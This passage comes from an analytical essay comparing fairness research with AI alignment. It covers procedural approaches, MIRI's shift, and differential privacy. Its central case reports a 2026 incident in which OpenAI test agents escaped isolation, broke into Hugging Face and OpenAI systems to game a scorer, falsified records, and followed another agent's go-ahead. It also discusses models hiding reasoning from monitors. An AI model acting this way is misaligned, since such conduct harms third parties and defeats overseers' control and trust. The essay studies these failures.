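| Transfer between languages | 21 | 7% |
| Factual reliability | 17 | 6% |

Dönmez and Falenska conclude that technical optimisation and safety constraints dominate. Their topic counts only partly support this, since preference optimisation and safety together account for 107 papers, or 38%. Safety stood out more when annotators labelled each paper's goal by hand, but the most common label was "underspecified", for papers whose abstracts did not clearly state the system's intended behaviour.

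The survey's more important finding is that researchers often refer to "values" or "fairness" without saying whose judgements they used or how far the results should generalise. Fairness researchers usually defined their terms more exactly, which made it possible to prove the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. If alignment researchers leave their targets vague, they may take longer to discover that those targets conflict.

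The survey cannot show whether alignment research is turning towards sociotechnical critique, because it does not compare earlier years with later ones. Its archive covers language technology, so it probably leaves out most agent-theoretic proofs about shutdown buttons. It does show that studies of culture and morality already appear alongside work on formal optimisation. If alignment research moves towards institutions, it may not go through a mainly formal period first.

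### A fair procedure instead of agreed values

People who disagree about what is right can sometimes agree on how to decide, which is the main reply to critics who say that alignment has no definite target. Gabriel and Ghazavi argued that reasonable people hold different moral views, so evidence and argument are unlikely to persuade everyone of a single theory. They hoped for principles that people with different outlooks could all endorse.

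In 2025, Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed a procedural version of this idea, in which AI is aligned with principles that come from a fair process rather than with a fixed set of human values. As LaCroix explains the view, a system may count as aligned even if people still disagree about values, provided that the process is inclusive, transparent and fair. This answers much of Großmann's first claim, because the process does not need everyone to share one set of values, and people can repeat it when their values change.

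Großmann finds the proposal more plausible than a search for the one correct value system, but argues that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. The choice of process can decide the result. In Mishra's example of three groups of raters, counting first places and holding a runoff produced different winners from the same rankings.

But moving a problem from values to procedures can be progress. Großmann's rejoinder would apply equally to parliaments and courts, whose procedures people also had to define. Citizens who disagree about taxes can still agree to settle the matter by election, and they would be worse off if they had to agree about taxes first. The rejoinder holds only if people disagree about procedures for AI as much as they do about values. They might, since a chatbot's users live in many countries and share no legislature.

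LaCroix objects, more specifically, that a fair process mainly helps with conflicts between principals and leaves the other two sources of misalignment in place. Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that a chatbot should discourage self-harm without lecturing people. The developer still needs a measurable stand-in for "without lecturing" to train the model on, and the assembly cannot easily check whether the finished model follows its decision.

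LaCroix also doubts that real institutions can make such a process completely legitimate, because people with more power, expertise and information will have more influence over it. New York City's hiring law lends this doubt some support, because it let employers decide whether they had to publish an audit. A developer could similarly hold an open consultation on its chatbot's principles and then decide in private which results to train on.

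## Where does the comparison with alignment break down?

A risk score affects people only when someone such as a judge or a loan officer uses it. Any harm it causes passes through an institution, which gave critics of fairness research a good reason to look beyond the model. An AI agent can cause harm more directly, because it runs programs and sends messages itself. It works towards a goal in many steps and may take some that nobody asked for. The model's tendency to stay within its instructions may therefore matter more than any property of COMPAS did.

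### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of this.

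Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, though nobody had planned this. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so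 the attack could not have improved their scores.

One reading is that the agents behaved badly. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. A few refused, and one wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical", so the circumstances did not force every agent to take part. But refusals seem to have been rare, since by the afternoon of 11 July the vast majority of agents then using the board were taking part. Training probably contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that fed into the main model and found that attempts to probe the test environment had become more frequent and that the training had rewarded them.

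The other reading is that OpenAI failed to contain the agents and to act on what its staff knew. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. OpenAI also ran the tests without the protections it gives its customers or the monitors it used on much of its other internal work. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

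One of the company's later experiments supports both readings. The model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. A sociotechnical critic could say that safety depends on the whole system, since the same model was dangerous in one setting and much safer in another. An alignment researcher could reply that a well-aligned model would not need such instructions to avoid attacking other companies' computers.

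METR cannot settle the matter, because its investigation excluded OpenAI's response and the company's own inquiry. The researchers also relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI concluded that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. That is reasonable, though a company also has an interest in attributing part of the failure to its software.

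In early July OpenAI's security team closed routes that agents had been using, and by 8 July agents had found others. This differs from the fairness cases, where a county that closes a gap in its bail procedure doesn't have to worry that the risk score will search for another. Containing agents therefore depends partly on how hard they try to escape.

Training models to behave well is not enough either. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this test. If 20,000 agents are running and 99.9% of them would refuse to attack another company, 20 would still be willing, and they might persuade others. One agent paused because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Developers need both better models and better containment, so the critics are right that improving the model is not enough. But their case for looking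 beyond the model first was stronger for risk scores than it is for agents.

### When the system can interfere with the test

Auditors of COMPAS could count its errors without worrying that it would alter the records, but agents in the July incident tried to alter records. Because they expected the scorer to inspect their work, many looked for ways to disguise what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it assessed.

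Testing can change the result even without falsification. Großmann cites a study by Kale and colleagues in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew that someone was watching. In another, by Deckenbach and colleagues, models trained further on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on those tests. Developers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and OpenAI is expanding its use of this method. But if developers train the model to avoid triggering the monitor, it may learn to hide its reasoning.

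Critics of fairness metrics can answer that measurement in their field was also open to interference. Defendants had reasons to lie on questionnaires, and New York employers could keep unfavourable audits off their websites. But in those cases people distorted the evidence, and a law could require them to disclose it. An agent that conceals its behaviour can mislead an honest developer as well as a regulator. Institutions still matter, because outside investigators need access that only the developer can give. METR could examine more than a thousand records because OpenAI chose to share them, and OpenAI kept the right to remove non-public information from the report.

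### Following intent and serving values

ProPublica and Northpointe mostly agreed about what COMPAS had done but disagreed about whether it was unfair. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, OpenAI and METR both treated the agents' behaviour as a failure. That judgement didn't require a theory of justice, and the harder questions were about what caused the behaviour.

The difference comes from two meanings of alignment. A system *follows intent* if it does what the responsible people asked, within the limits they set. It *serves human values* if what it does is also good for the people it affects. The hospital program that predicted costs instead of illness followed intent fairly well but did not serve human values. The agents in July went beyond what anyone had asked. The comparison with fairness applies mainly to serving human values.

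Critics can reply that intent is less definite than it looks. Großmann points out that it may mean an explicit instruction, a broader goal, or a result the user would have endorsed. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant to get her deposit back, and it sends the landlord 40 emails in a day. She may say the assistant did what she wanted if he pays, but that she never intended it if he complains to the police.

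Permission also depends on facts outside the model. OpenAI had asked its agents to break into software, so an attack on the assigned target counted as success and a similar attack on Hugging Face as misconduct. Someone has to decide which systems an agent may touch, tell the agent, and make clear who can change the rule. The agent that accepted another agent's go-ahead was wrong about who could change the rule. But these are reasons to state permissions clearly, which people can do without agreeing about justice. Other cases may be unclear, but the July break-in was not, since many of the agents had recognised the limit themselves.

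A larger objection is that following intent may be the wrong goal, since an agent that perfectly obeys a criminal is aligned with the criminal's intent. If researchers solved only the problem of making agents follow intent, the dispute over values would still arise whenever someone decided what an agent should do.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, divide the field further. They identify three ideals that researchers call alignment:

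| Ideal | What researchers want to align | What they want to align it with |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behaviour | The developer's intentions |
| Social judiciousness | Systems in actual use | An outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover avoidance | What a future, very capable system aims for | Aims that do not lead it to take control |

Social judiciousness is closest to the concerns of fairness researchers. It treats AI as part of a social system and covers systems that do exactly what their makers want, such as a recommendation program that keeps people clicking while making them more polarised.

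The three ideals can conflict. Suppose a developer reduces a model's *hallucinations*, the false statements it presents as fact. This makes the model more reliable and may limit the spread of misinformation, so it serves the first two ideals. A researcher worried about takeover might object because the change also makes the model more competent, and so better able to pursue bad aims if it has them. The same researcher might worry about a model that better understands its own situation, because it could use this knowledge to evade oversight or deliberately underperform in a test.

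This conflict is weaker than the one between calibration and equal error rates, which follows from arithmetic. Jha and colleagues argue that some interventions help one ideal and harm another, but they do not measure how often this happens. A developer might also avoid the conflict by reducing hallucinations and strengthening oversight at the same time.

They also distinguish harm caused by incompetence from harm caused by misdirected competence. Predictive policing software that has learned biased associations is an example of the first, and an AI takeover would be an example of the second. Fairness researchers could often treat better prediction as an improvement, but a more capable hacking agent does more damage if it strays from its assigned task.

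Jha and colleagues recommend separate reviewers and conferences for the different ideals. This could stop researchers from judging a study by a standard it wasn't meant to meet. But it might also leave people who study AI takeover unaware of what others have learned about institutions. That knowledge would be useful after an incident caused partly by people not sharing warnings.

### Where did the agent theorists go?

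If alignment research were following the path of fairness research, some people who lost confidence in formal theory would now be studying the organisations that build and use AI. The best-documented case of this loss of confidence is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced early work on corrigibility.

MIRI began to focus on *agent foundations*, the study of how an idealised agent should reason and make decisions, including when it is part of the world it reasons about, in 2013, according to its strategy update of January 2024. In 2017 the institute turned to more engineering-heavy work, most of which it kept private. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

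With this move, Soares and his colleagues sought a new foundation for AI that would not depend on *gradient descent*, the method of repeated small adjustments developers use to train neural networks. They were not turning to experiments on models like today's. When the project stalled, they expected their next ideas to differ from approaches popular elsewhere.

MIRI's next major change was towards politics. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI development. The public reaction to ChatGPT had encouraged this hope. By July 2026, MIRI described alignment research on its website as "a fairly small part of our activities". According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), its governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at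 the International Conference on Machine Learning that summer.

A sociotechnical critic can fairly point out that MIRI, the best-known institute for agent theory, ended up working on treaties and public opinion, but its reasons were different. Selbst and colleagues thought that researchers had misdescribed fairness by treating it as a property of a model, and the fairness critics wanted to know how courts and employers make decisions. MIRI still thought that controlling a system smarter than people was the right technical problem, and wanted governments to halt development because nobody was close to solving it. One of its staff disagreed with the new priorities and argued that the institute could contribute more in the long run through research, including technical work on safety standards.

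Many other alignment researchers chose experiments. Jha and colleagues describe people who worry about future takeovers but study present-day models, using stand-ins such as a model's apparent goals or preferences. The tests of whether models resist shutdown are examples, as is much of METR's work. In 2020 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, had already published an overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them for the training methods then in use. Laufer and colleagues' labels could be used to measure the shift among FAccT papers, but these examples do not show how large the shift in alignment was, or how many people changed direction rather than joining later.

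The shift to experiments weakens the analogy because experiments can correct bad theory without anyone having to study institutions. An agent theorist who assumes that models resist shutdown can test this by trying to shut a model down. But an experiment may leave out the same things as the theory. Fairness researchers tested their definitions on the COMPAS data for years without observing a judge. Similarly, a study of one model's obedience leaves out the staff decisions about whether to keep running it, which mattered in July.

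Agent theory has survived in smaller groups. In 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave to continue their research independently. Garrabrant had developed *Cartesian frames*, a way to derive the boundary between an agent and its surroundings instead of assuming it. The same year, ALTER reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel, who had worked with Vanessa Kosoy on *infra-Bayesianism*, a theory of how to reason when all the hypotheses under consideration may be false.

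Formal papers on alignment still appear at academic conferences. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact, cites two from 2026: *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Akash Agrawal and colleagues, and a paper on the causal foundations of collective agency. Nayebi and Thornley have also published new theorems about shutdown since 2024. In this respect the two histories look alike, since fairness theorists also kept proving theorems after their field's best-known conference had broadened its scope.

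### Fields where formal definitions lasted

Anyone who treats fairness research as the precedent for alignment has to explain why cryptography is a worse one. Practical systems are built on cryptographers' exact definitions of secrecy. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a code could also solve a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The proof doesn't cover a user who leaves the password on a desk, but people still find the encryption useful.

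Differential privacy is a closer comparison because its use affects public policy. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have ever evaded tax. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say yes for heads or no for tails. People who have evaded tax say yes 75% of the time, and people who have not say yes 25% of the time. A yes is weak evidence about any one person, because the coin may have produced it. But if 400 people say yes, the researcher can estimate that 30% have evaded tax, because 0.75 × 300 + 0.25 × 700 = 400.

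The general definition limits how much one person's data can change the chance of any result:

P(result | her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result | different data for her)

In the survey, the largest ratio is 75% to 25%, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate statistics. If the researcher asks two such questions with separate coin tosses, the guarantee still limits the ratio for the two answers together, to at most 3 × 3 = 9.

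The US Census Bureau used this approach for the 2020 census. The law requires it to keep individual answers confidential, and its own tests had suggested that someone could reconstruct many people's records from the tables published after the 2010 census. It therefore added random noise to most local counts but left each state's total population exact.

Demographers objected that the Bureau had exaggerated the danger and that the noise would distort figures for small places and minority groups. Alabama sued, partly because states use the local counts to draw electoral districts, but in 2021 a federal court declined to block the method. After complaints about accuracy, the Bureau allowed a larger ε and settled on 19.61 for the redistricting data. At that value e^ε is more than 300 million, so the formal limit alone guarantees very little privacy, although the noise may protect people better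 in practice than the worst case suggests. The definition became established, but the Bureau still had to decide how to weigh privacy against accurate maps, which could not be settled mathematically.

This definition lasted, while quantitative definitions of test fairness faded after 1976, partly because privacy doesn't have to be a comparison. In Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Katrina Ligett observes that one can define how much privacy a person has without knowing how anyone else's data is treated, whereas unfairness often appears only by comparison. Emma Pierson gives an example of the difficulty this causes. One medical algorithm is 40% accurate for both Black and White patients. Another is 60% accurate for Black patients and 80% for White patients, so it is less equal but better for both groups.

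Following intent resembles privacy more than fairness because it can be judged without comparing people. For example, whether an agent entered a computer without permission doesn't depend on how many others did so. But serving the values of a divided public does require comparisons between people, and a formal definition of that goal is likely to run into the same disputes as fairness metrics.

Differential privacy also had the advantage that engineers choose the source of the noise and can prove how it behaves. Developers don't design a neural network's behaviour so directly. They train the network and then have to find out what it does, which is why some researchers hope to build systems that make guarantees easier to prove. Models that are safe individually can also be misused in combination, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Erik Jones and colleagues, 2025) argues.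 Differential privacy provides a rule for adding up the risk from several uses, but alignment researchers have no comparably general rule for groups of agents.

These conditions favour formal work on the barriers around an agent more than on its values. Engineers can specify which computers an agent may reach, and they build the software that enforces the limit. OpenAI had tested its barriers before July, but the agents still got through by using previously unknown flaws in another company's software.
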